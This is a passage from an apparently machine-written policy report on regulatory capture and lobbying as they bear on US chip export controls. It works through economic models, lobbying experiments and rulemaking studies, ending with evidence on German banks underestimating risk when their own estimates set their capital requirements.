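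The model's weakest point for chip policy is its assumption that regulators are rewarded for their findings. American civil servants do not receive bonuses in proportion to the sales their findings stop, and BIS staff can earn more in the industry they regulate. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature wants what is best for the public, which they call an oversimplification.

A future job may be the cheapest favour a firm can offer a regulator, because the firm gets an employee for its money. If a unit of benefit costs the firm 1.25 instead of 2, the reward for honesty has to rise from 50 to 80. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, give another reason a firm may prefer job offers to bribes. By openly hiring lenient regulators, a firm shows current ones that it rewards leniency, but it cannot advertise a bribe. They still find that banning these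 jobs outright is usually less efficient than allowing or forbidding them depending on what the regulator reported.

### Giving way to avoid a fight

An agency may also weaken a rule because defending it is exhausting. Carpenter and Moss distinguish this kind of capture, in which industry threatens political or legal retaliation, from implicit bribery. In Groll and O'Halloran's model of it, an agency proposes a rule and the industry then works to weaken the rule through testimony, lobbying or lawsuits.

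Suppose a rule's strictness is measured from 0 upwards, and the industry wants 0 while the agency wants 10. Lobbying costs the industry the square of its effort, and each unit of effort puts a burden of 4 on the agency in time and trouble. The agency's best proposal is 16. The industry then spends 8 units of effort weakening the rule, and the final strictness is 8, which is 2 below what the agency wanted. This gap equals the agency's burden per unit of lobbying (4) divided by twice the factor that multiplies squared effort in the industry's cost (1 here).

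If lobbying becomes five times cheaper for the industry, the gap grows to 10, so the agency proposes no regulation and the industry has no reason to lobby. Groll and O'Halloran suggest this as a definition of agency capture. This is a problem for anyone who measures influence by counting meetings or lobbying expenses, because both would be lowest when capture is most complete.

In this model, if Congress wants a strictness of 8, it should appoint officials who want 10, because industry pressure will weaken the rules. By contrast, when the problem was getting honest advice, an official with some sympathy for the firm did better because the firm told that official more. The right appointment to run chip controls therefore depends on whether a lack of information or industry pressure is the greater problem at BIS.

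BIS has some protection against this kind of pressure because chip rules are largely exempt from lawsuits and advance public comment. Companies can still go to Congress or the White House, and press for changes after a rule takes effect.

### Doing the work for officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time on politicians who already agree with them, which is odd if the purpose is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour. A legislator cares about many issues but has a small staff, and a lobbyist offers policy analysis, draft amendments, speeches and intelligence about what other members will do. This help lets the legislator do more on the lobbyist's issue without changing the legislator's opinions.

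Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours and always divides its work in the same proportions, with a fifth going to chip exports. If a lobbyist hands over 20 hours of finished work on chip exports, the office has 120 hours' worth of work. A fifth of that is 24, so total work on chips rises by only 4 hours, and staff shift the other 16 hours they saved to other subjects. In an office that gives chips three fifths of its time, the same gift adds 12 hours. The lobbyist should therefore help the strongest supporters most.

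The lobbyist does better still by offering one hour of help for every hour the staff put in. The first office keeps its 20 hours on chips, the lobbyist adds 20, and the total doubles. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant of this kind, because only the legislator can offer an amendment or call in a favour from a colleague.

Groups without money for campaigns can also give this kind of help. Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will welcome like-minded research organisations that have nothing else to offer. Exchange models of lobbying cannot easily explain why legislators would do so.

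Hall and Miler extend the argument to legislators who contest an agency's decisions. Contesting a decision takes a lot of work and brings a legislator little reward, so legislators are more likely to do it when a lobbyist does the work for them. The agency then sees that ignoring the legislator could lead to a damaging investigation. A chipmaker could influence BIS this way without speaking to anyone there, by preparing questions for a committee member who already dislikes the controls.

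The same reasoning should apply inside an agency whose licensing staff has shrunk while its subject has become harder. An official who already believes that American chips should dominate foreign markets may receive a company's ready-made analysis of how to achieve that. The company has not lied, and the official could truthfully tell an interviewer that it had not changed their mind, although the policy might never have gone forward without its work. An official who holds the opposite view and gets no such help has to do the analysis from scratch.

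### Subjects too complex for the agency

Some subjects are so technical that an agency cannot build its own expertise. In McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the firm holds the knowledge, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. McCarty finds that the more complex the policy, the more outcomes favour the firm.

A simplified example, which is not McCarty's own, shows why. Suppose that if the agency writes a rule by guesswork, the expected harm to the public is 4. If it adopts the firm's scheme instead, the harm is the square of the scheme's bias towards the firm. An agency that cares only about the public should accept any bias up to 2. If the subject becomes harder and the expected harm from guesswork rises to 9, the firm can ask for a bias of 3. But the agency can also ban the activity. If the harm from a ban is 6.25,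 the firm can never get a bias above 2.5, however complex the subject becomes. The limit is lower still if leaving the activity unregulated would do less harm than a ban.

The official in this example is honest and chooses correctly every time. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book on capture, draws the same lesson from McCarty's work. Relying on the industry may serve the public better than a ban or no rule at all, and an industry advantage in a complex field does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter add that regulators can sometimes overcome complexity, as in American drug regulation, which produces information that helps them do so.

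McCarty also finds that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. A chipmaker that developed a reliable way to report a chip's location, for example, would show BIS that requiring one was feasible. An unsympathetic agency may therefore learn less than a friendly one, and it cannot make up the difference because it can learn only by watching the firm.

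McCarty's assumptions fit some parts of chip policy better than others. BIS can test a chip's speed itself, but it relies much more on companies for information about order backlogs and training computation, as his model assumes. If McCarty is right, rules on those subjects should lean further towards industry than performance limits do, and the lean should have grown since BIS lost staff.

### Rivals who can answer

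A regulator may not need expertise if someone else will correct the firm. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when competition between informants brings out the truth. Their informants can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, so a sceptical regulator can learn everything from a single firm by treating silence as bad news. They show that rival informants can bring out the truth even when the regulator takes whatever evidence it receives at face value.

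Suppose the loosest safe limit for a chip, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4. The chipmaker publishes only the tests that make 0.9 look safe. An opponent of exports who has the same tests prefers a limit of 0.4 to 0.9, and so publishes the rest. If the opponent publishes only tests that point to 0.1, the chipmaker has the same reason to publish the others. Only 0.4 leaves neither side with a reason to publish more.

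This works because, for every wrong limit, at least one informed party prefers the right one. Hearing from several companies helps little if they all want to sell. Suppose the opponent is replaced by a server maker that also profits from exports and likes a limit of 0.6 best. Among limits higher than the safe limit of 0.4, it prefers 0.4 only to those above 0.8, which are further from 0.6. The chipmaker can therefore publish selected evidence that points to 0.8, twice the safe limit, and nobody will correct it.

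For rivalry between informants to work, the opponent must also have the same facts. It therefore works best on chip speed, which BIS can check for itself anyway, and worst on the order backlog, which outsiders cannot see.

Finally, the regulator must be able to check what the parties tell it. If they make claims without evidence, the chipmaker can say 0.9 and the opponent 0.1, and the regulator cannot use Milgrom and Roberts' argument to choose between them. An agency that lacks the engineers to read a test report is in much the same position, even if the report is genuine.

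Opposed groups can also make capture worse. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an environmental group that wants less production gains when the legislature doesn't know the firm's costs, because an uninformed legislature orders less from a high-cost firm. The group would therefore pay the agency to hide proof that costs are high, while the firm would pay it to hide proof that costs are low, and the two pressures add up. The firm earns more as the environmentalists grow stronger, unless the legislature can do without the firm. Consumers who want more output have no such power, because they gain when the truth comes out and the agency can only offer to hide evidence.

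Something similar could happen with licences. Suppose the government allows unlimited sales of a chip that BIS staff prove harmless, no sales of one they prove dangerous, and limited sales when they report no proof either way. A group that opposes exports then gains if staff hide proof that a chip is harmless, and the chipmaker gains if they hide proof that it is dangerous. If the government instead refused sales whenever staff reported no proof, only the opponents could gain from a hidden finding. BIS would need to know whether a company's opponent benefits from a better-informed agency before treating that opponent as a check on the company.

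### Paying for both sides of the evidence

Rival informants can correct each other only if someone has gathered the evidence. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole modelled how to pay investigators to gather it when nobody can observe their effort and their pay can depend only on the resulting decision.

Suppose an official may loosen a limit, tighten it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence for either change costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The official changes the rule only if all the evidence found is on one side. A single investigator who gets a bonus when the rule changes is tempted to search one side only, since evidence on the other side may cancel the first result. The bonus must be 12.5 to make two searches as attractive as one. The investigator's expected pay is then 6, while the two searches cost 2.

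Two advocates cost less than a single investigator. One earns a bonus if the rule loosens and the other if it tightens, and a bonus of 4.17 is enough to make each of them search. Their combined expected pay is 2, which equals the cost of the two searches. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus for changing the rule will make a single investigator do both, but two advocates will still do one each.

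The saving depends on paying both advocates. If the official hears only from the advocate for a looser limit, the official loosens it in 40 cases out of 100, and in 16 of those an opposing advocate would have found evidence that cancels the first advocate's. Chip rules may be closer to this one-sided arrangement, because a company that stands to gain billions from a sale will pay for its own evidence, while the public has no comparable investigator unless the government hires one.

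Advocates also lobby to counteract each other's lobbying. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in 1994 that groups lobby friendly legislators when the other side has been trying to win them over. According to Hall and Deardorff, the model implies that both sides concentrate on undecided legislators, lobby their weak allies less, and ignore their strongest allies. Hall and Deardorff object that lobbyists concentrate on allies. If the two sides' lobbying does cancel out, researchers may find no link between lobbying and policy even though either side would have won if the other had not lobbied.

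### What each model predicts

The table lists the observable predictions of each model, including the models of advice and persuasion, for chip rules and similar rules elsewhere.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims nobody can check | Companies are precise when they concede something and vague when they ask for looser rules; officials discount both | Officials adopt companies' unsupported figures, and rules are too loose on average |
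| Evidence a firm can withhold | Companies document good news and leave gaps where the news is bad | Companies volunteer damaging figures as often as helpful ones |
| Tests the firm designs | Company tests almost never fail a harmless sale but pass some harmful ones | Company tests err equally in both directions |
| Lobbying that officials can check | Checks keep finding some false claims, and more when checking is expensive | False claims are no more common where checking is hard |
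| Hidden findings | Where firms have most to lose, rules are blunt and leave officials little discretion | Officials have wide discretion and weak rewards for honesty, yet report findings that cost firms heavily |
| Threat of a fight | Agencies propose weak rules where lobbying is cheap for industry, sometimes with no visible lobbying | Agencies propose equally strict rules whatever it costs industry to fight them |
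| Lobbying as a subsidy | Lobbyists help their strongest allies most; those allies do more, but their views stay the same | Lobbyists concentrate on undecided officials, who then change position |
| Complex subjects | Rules lean further towards industry as subjects become more technical, even with honest officials | The lean is the same on simple and technical subjects |
| Rival informants | Opposed parties with the same checkable evidence correct each other; companies that want the same outcome do not | Rules are no more accurate where informed opponents take part |
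| Paid advocates | Officials see evidence on both sides when both sides have funding | One-sided funding produces equally balanced evidence |
| Lobbying against lobbying | Groups lobby undecided officials most, and allies when opponents have approached them | Groups lobby firm allies heavily even when no opponent is active |

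## Experiments on whether people discount interested advice

Most of the models assume that listeners know what the speaker wants and allow for it. Laboratory experimenters can test this by setting the speaker's interest and seeing how listeners respond. Other researchers have sent information to randomly chosen politicians and watched what they did. The laboratory listeners trusted interested speakers too much, while in several of the field trials a lobbyist's message changed almost nothing.

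### Claims that listeners cannot check

Cai and Wang (2003, journal version 2006) tested the theory of cheap talk in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, using students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender, who then reported a number, true or false, to the receiver. The receiver guessed the drawn number. Receivers earned most by guessing correctly, while senders earned most when the guess exceeded the true number by a fixed gap that both players knew. No two students played each other more than once.

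The table gives correlations, where 0 means knowing one number doesn't help you predict the other and 1 means the two move together perfectly.

| Gap between what sender and receiver want | True number and message, in theory | True number and message, actual | Message and guess, in theory | Message and guess, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
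| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, messages carried less information as the gap widened. But except at the smallest gap, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers relied more on the messages. At a gap of 4, a receiver should in theory ignore the message and guess 5 every time, which earns 71.6 points a round on average. The students playing receiver earned 65.8, although the messages contained enough information for a careful receiver to beat 71.6. When a sender reported 5, for instance, the true number averaged 3.25. Receivers knew that senders wanted a high guess but still did not mark the reports down enough. Senders gained from this, earning 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5.

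Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of the students to a type. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed them. Other senders added the gap to the true number, and other receivers subtracted it. In theory this adding and subtracting has no end, but the students stopped at some point. One session ran for 31 rounds, with the true number revealed after each, and the students showed no clear sign of learning to take it further.

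Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern with Taiwanese participants, although play came closer to the theory in a simpler version with three numbers. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* describes 25 years of such experiments in much the same way, with senders naively adding to the true figure.

The participants were strangers who played for small sums of money and communicated only through a single number. They had no colleagues or second source to consult, and a sender caught exaggerating lost nothing. The results are good evidence that knowing about a bias is not enough for people to correct for it fully. They are much weaker evidence of how large the error would be for a licensing officer who has handled the same company's applications for years.

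### Silence

In theory, a firm gains nothing by withholding a report it could show, because a sceptical regulator assumes the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which senders chose whether to disclose what they knew. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

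How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. If chipmakers judge officials equally well, they will hide more from a trusting agency than from a suspicious one.

A small error in how a listener interprets silence can lead to a limit that is much too loose. Suppose officials choosing a limit on a scale from 0 to 1 take silence to mean that the safe limit is 0.3. Every firm whose own report shows a lower safe limit then stays silent. If all values are equally likely, the safe limits for those firms average 0.15, so the limit officials set for them is twice the average safe limit.

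Feedback offers some hope, but a regulator gets it only by finding out later what a firm left out, which is easier for a chip's speed than for an order backlog. Officials also have to stay long enough to learn from it, and BIS has been losing experienced licensing staff.

### Public affairs professionals in a lobbying game

Students may be poor stand-ins for people who lobby for a living. In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) had 142 students and 30 public affairs professionals play the same game. The professionals, recruited at two conferences in the Netherlands, played for four times as much money.

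The sender saw a disk, which was white with probability two thirds and black otherwise, and could pay to send a message about its colour. The responder, whose position was like the policymaker's, then chose between two actions. The sender always wanted the second action, but the responder wanted it only if the disk was black, so a sender with a white disk had a reason to bluff.

Theory predicted that senders would always send a message when the disk was black and a quarter of the time when it was white. They actually sent one for 73 percent of black disks and 46 percent of white ones. Responders gave senders what they wanted after 27 percent of cheap messages and 52 percent of messages that cost three times as much. They were right to take the expensive messages more seriously, since senders bluffed less often when messages cost more.

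Responders still trusted the messages too much. At those rates, the disk was black only about 44 percent of the time after a message, and acting on the message paid only if that chance was above 67 percent. Responders would have earned more at either price by ignoring every message.

The professionals differed from the students mainly as senders. They sent a message on 87 percent of black disks, against 70 percent for students, and bluffed equally often. Three of the 15 professional senders never bluffed and always reported a black disk, which Potters and van Winden connect to lobbyists' professional rule never to "cheat or misinform". Without those three and the few students who played the same way, most of the differences disappear. The evidence for any difference is weak, since only three of the 15 sessions used professionals and the published tests use a 10 percent significance level.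 An earlier working paper on the experiment, *The Performance of Professionals and Students in an Experimental Study of Lobbying*, found no significant difference between the two groups.

As responders, the professional lobbyists did no better than the students and were no harder to persuade, at least in a game this abstract. The result may not apply to policymakers, since the lobbyists were playing that role and no one in the experiment had ever had to decide on a licence.

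### Briefings for legislators

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran an experiment in an American state legislature. A staff member of its bipartisan veterans' caucus briefed 76 legislators one-to-one on what veterans' bills would change and what they would cost. Each legislator was briefed on four bills chosen at random from 16, and the other 12 served as a comparison. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1 percent of the others.

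One bill had a serious drafting error, and the staffer's briefing covered it critically. Legislators who heard that briefing were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had fixed the error by then. This is only one bill, picked out after the fact, but the result suggests that legislators were listening to the content. The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour for allies predicts something similar.

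The staffer had no stake in the bills, and no registered lobbyist in the state represented veterans. So the experiment shows that legislators use information from a source they trust when nobody disputes the information.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then tested advocates who did have a stake. The first of their four trials took place in the same legislature a year later. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators, and the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. The other three trials took place in a north-eastern state, where a private college's lobbyist and then the president of a trade association for colleges sent legislators material on education funding, and the researchers counted tweets of support.

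| Trial | Who supplied the information | How | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | In person | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Camp and colleagues, first | Citizen advocate | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| First, second group | Caucus staffer | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Second | College lobbyist | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Third | College lobbyist | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
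| Fourth | Trade association president | Email | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a measurable effect on legislators. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists but are persuaded by the same information from a staffer.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain than it looks from the table. By chance, the staffer's group included more briefings on two popular bills. When the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell from 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The trial therefore does not establish that legislators treated the two sources differently, although Zelizer's earlier result makes it plausible.

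The email trials are a weak test of persuasion for a different reason. In the second and third, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only the fact sheet varied. A legislator could have believed the fact sheet and still not tweeted. In the fourth, the comparison group heard nothing from the association's president, but nobody in either group tweeted, so there were no tweets to compare.

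Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that the setting matters. In Yan's experiment, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In an experiment by Grose and colleagues, lobbyists approached legislators' staff about an education budget item. The legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of making the case in the capitol building.

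### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

Mayors in Brazil can adopt many policies on their own authority, so they resemble regulators more than legislators do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments conducted there with the national confederation of municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how effective a programme for young children would be. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for seeing the result of a study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they moved their estimates towards the study's finding. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though apparently less than was statistically justified. About a quarter did not change their estimate.

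In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent.

Hjort and colleagues note that the session came from a trusted organisation and well-known universities. The letters were also cheap and easy to introduce, and a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. Nobody at the session stood to profit from the letters. The result shows that one short meeting can change policy when officials trust the source, so brevity alone cannot explain the failures in the American trials.

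### Which result applies to a technical agency

The experiments conflict partly because they measure different things. Laboratory listeners had to choose a number or an action every round, based only on the message and the odds. Legislators could take no action, and usually took none. They also had to consider their parties, constituents and colleagues, which could outweigh a lobbyist's fact sheet even if they fully believed it.

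In this respect an official at BIS is more like the laboratory listener. The official has to put a figure in the rule, and if the only estimate of Huawei's output comes from a company that wants to export, that estimate may well influence the figure even after the official discounts it. Also, the bills in the lobbying trials were already drafted, whereas BIS talked to companies about technical limits while it was still writing the 2022 rule. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more at the drafting stage, which their trials did not cover.

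The four trials could not measure the influence of lasting relationships. The lobbyists already knew the legislature well, and the researchers randomised only one more approach, so any influence those relationships had built up was present in both groups. Nvidia deals with BIS year after year, and that relationship may matter far more than any single submission. It could make officials harder to fool, because they remember which claims turned out to be false and the company has a reputation to protect. It could also work like the dinners and make officials more inclined to agree.

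None of these experiments tested how a regulator's technical staff respond to advice, and none dealt with chips or computing power. A simple, direct test would give licensing officers the same estimate of Huawei's output, attributed at random to a chipmaker, a university or an intelligence agency, and ask what performance limit they would recommend. If the recommendations barely differed, that would suggest the officers resemble the trusting listeners in the laboratory experiments, unless they had good reason to think all three sources equally reliable.

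## Statistical studies of lobbying and rulemaking in other industries

Statistical studies cover real rules and the lobbyists and companies that try to shape them, whereas none of the trials involved a regulator writing a rule. But researchers cannot choose who lobbies, as experimenters can choose who hears from whom. Companies lobby hardest on the rules that matter most to them and tend to ask for changes they think they can get, so a company that lobbied and got its way might have succeeded without lobbying. The best studies use comparisons that reduce this problem, though often by measuring something narrower than influence over a rule.

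### Expertise or access

A company that hires a lobbyist may be paying for the lobbyist's knowledge of a subject or for their relationship with the official making the decision. If it is mainly paying for the relationship, its informational advantage explains less of its influence.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used the lobbying reports filed with the US Senate from 1999 to 2008, which name about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they spent at least a quarter of each year's work, by value, on the same issue.

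The researchers first looked at legislators who changed committees. If a legislator moves from health to defence, a lobbyist valued for knowing about health care should keep working on health care, while one valued for knowing the legislator should start working on defence. Connected lobbyists tended to take up the legislator's new issues. On average, a lobbyist and a legislator had 0.16 new issues in common after the move, and a connection raised that by 17 to 77 percent, depending on how fully the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. Specialists followed legislators to new issues less than other lobbyists did, and lobbyists did not follow legislators of the other party at all.

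In theory, a legislator learns more from informants with opposite biases, so one who wants information should be more willing to listen to the other party's lobbyists if they know the subject. Among the nonspecialist lobbyists connected to a legislator, 17 percent came from the other party, and among specialists the share was about 9 percentage points higher. If lobbying were a simple exchange of favours, we would not expect this difference. But specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 percent of a legislator's connected lobbyists, while nonspecialists from the legislator's own party made up 59 percent.

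Clients also paid more for connections than for expertise.

| What the researchers compared | Connections | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a job with at least one suitable lobbyist on it | 8 to 10% higher | 3 to 5% higher |
| Price associated with an individual lobbyist | 6 to 10% higher for those with many connections | No higher for specialists |
| Earnings when conditions are favourable | Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when their party held power | Specialists earned no more when spending on their issue rose |

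These prices reflect what is scarce, which may differ from what persuades legislators. Nvidia does not need to buy knowledge of chips from a lobbying firm. It may only need to pay someone to get its engineers a meeting, where the engineers would do the persuading. Bertrand and colleagues allow for this, noting that the experts may come from industry or universities.

Lobbying records would also miss those engineers. As Bertrand and colleagues describe the rules, people must register only if lobbying takes up more than 20 percent of their working time and they make more than one contact in a quarter. An engineer who spends one afternoon explaining chip design to officials need not register. The records also omit some former congressional officials who work at lobbying firms. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020) found that a firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when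 such an official joined it in a related job without registering as a lobbyist.

When a US senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator lose a contact but keep their knowledge of policy, which makes it easier to separate the effect of access from that of expertise. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that these lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent, immediately and for the long term, and fell further if the senator was senior. *The Power of K Street*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice.

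The main threat to this result is that less able staff may have worked for senators whose careers were already declining, so the lobbyists' revenue was falling anyway. But revenue dropped abruptly when the senator left office, not gradually. It also dropped after a small number of unexpected departures, according to a passage from the working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

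The 24 percent drop reflects more than lost access. A former aide also knows what the senator wants and how the office works, and that knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves office. The remaining 76 percent likewise reflects more than expertise, because most lobbyists know more than one politician.

Both studies concern Congress, whose members decide on dozens of subjects and have little time for each. A BIS licensing officer who works only on semiconductors can better judge a stranger's technical argument, so access may matter less with such officers. It probably matters more with the senior officials and White House staff who make the main decisions.

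### Influence on the text of rules

When an agency publishes a proposed rule before the final one, researchers can check whether the text moved towards what commenters wanted. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the share of comments from businesses rose.

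Businesses may succeed partly because they send more useful comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies often have the only data on what a rule would cost them. If useful comments explain their success, some of the changes they won will have made the rules better. The survey is modest evidence for this explanation, since former officials would rather say they responded to facts than to pressure.

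Comparing a proposed rule with the final one can also overstate the industry's influence if the agency expected pressure and proposed a stricter rule than it wanted. In the worked example of Groll and O'Halloran's model, the final rule is 8 units weaker than the proposal but only 2 units weaker than the rule the agency wanted.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the later stage in which the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, reviews an agency's rule. In a sample of more than 1,500 rules, lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Groups probably lobby most on rules that are already in dispute and so likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee corrected for this with a statistical model of which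 rules attract lobbying, but this correction depends on the model being right.

*Comments that Count* (2026) examines letters that listed companies sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, commenting on rules about how companies are run. It found that most of these letters favoured managers, and that the companies that sent them tended to be less well governed. The SEC was more likely to cite companies' letters in its final rules and to make material changes that matched them, particularly when the letters took the managers' side.

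An agency's citation of a comment is weaker evidence of influence than a change to the rule. According to Tran and colleagues, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from groups with ample resources. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge these groups on paper to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy. Counting citations would therefore overstate the influence of the groups most likely to sue. Even when a change accompanies a citation, it may have had another cause, such as a complaint from a different agency.

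None of these methods can detect what companies achieved before a rule was proposed. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used share prices to study this stage. The Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, wrote many of the rules under the Dodd–Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. It also published logs of its meetings with companies. Libgober identified which firms had met the Board before it proposed each rule, found when the rule became public, and tracked share prices minute by minute.

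In the minutes and hours after the proposals came out, firms that had met the Board gained tens of billions of dollars more in market value than Libgober would otherwise have expected. They also outperformed their most similar competitors that had not met the Board, though by less. Firms that sent comments gained too when the Board issued the final rule, but their closest competitors that had sent none gained almost as much. Libgober attributes the difference to timing, since a meeting reaches senior officials while they still have the most freedom to choose, whereas comments arrive when much of the rule is settled.

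The rules often depended on definitions. One rule limited "debit card networks", and the Board had to decide whether American Express and PayPal ran such networks. Visa and Mastercard argued that the two companies did, but the Board disagreed, which spared them a price ceiling. In their letters, companies also asked the Board to change how it calculated a formula, delay a rule, or keep the wording vague enough to negotiate over later. A chipmaker could make the same requests about the formula for total processing performance.

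Libgober calls the idea that the meetings caused the gains "more speculative, although plausible". Firms with the most at stake are the most likely to ask for a meeting, and their shares would also rise most if a rule turned out milder than investors had feared. Comparing each firm with a similar competitor only partly solves this problem, because no two banks have the same exposure to a rule. Shareholder gains would also not be enough to show capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because a company may have improved the rule by using its meeting to point out a cost that the Board had overlooked.

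The comment studies give moderate support to the view that businesses get more from rulemaking than other groups do. But Tran and colleagues note that newer studies, which used computers to analyse large numbers of comments, found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what final rules contained.

### Comments from groups that a company funds

An official may give more weight to a claim when an independent organisation repeats it. In 2021, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, with Raymond Fisman and Brad Hackinen, examined how independent such organisations are. Their paper, *Hall of Mirrors*, combined tax filings listing grants from large companies' charitable foundations with comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2015.

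Nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from it. The grantees' comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

Companies may simply give to groups that already agree with them. The timing suggests that grants do affect whether a group speaks up, but a grant could do this without changing anyone's opinion, as in Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour for allies. A company may also give more just when a subject is becoming important to everyone, including the nonprofit. The third finding is the weakest evidence of influence, because it concerns the agency's discussion and not the binding text. Love's results suggest that an agency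 may discuss a position at length and then reject it.

A funded comment can still mislead an honest official who doesn't know about the funding. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a chip sale is harmless and will approve it if that estimate reaches 0.5. An informed organisation is twice as likely to support a harmless sale as a harmful one. One supporting comment raises the estimate to 0.46, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.63. If the second organisation only repeated the first one's view, the estimate should stay at 0.46, but an official who thinks the comments are independent will approve the sale.

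Even if the official knew about the grant, that would not be a reason to ignore the second comment, because the funded research group may have done its own work and reached the same answer. If a think tank supports a chipmaker's estimate of how many chips Huawei can make, it would help to know whether the think tank had any data that the chipmaker did not supply.

### When a firm's own estimate sets its obligations

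Chip rules increasingly depend on statements and figures that exporters report about themselves. The closest measured parallel comes from German banking. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened when regulators let banks estimate the risk of their own loans.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, known as capital, so that the owners absorb losses first. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital. Under the older rules, every loan in a broad category needed the same share of capital, however risky the borrower was. In 2007 Germany introduced an international standard called Basel II, which let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula converted the estimate into a capital requirement, so a lower estimate meant less capital. Supervisors had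 to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, and often waited for more data first. For several years, the same bank therefore held some loans whose risk estimates determined how much capital it needed and others whose estimates did not. This let Behn and colleagues make an unusually clean comparison. For example, a manufacturer might borrow from two banks in the same year, when the first bank's loan has moved to the new system and the second bank's has not. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default in the next year, but only the first saves capital by estimating low.

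For the same borrower in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates set the bank's capital requirement than when they did not. The lower estimates reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent for a typical borrower. If a bank whose estimate did not set its requirement put the chance of default at the median of 0.38 percent, a bank whose estimate did would have put it at roughly 0.27 to 0.30 percent.

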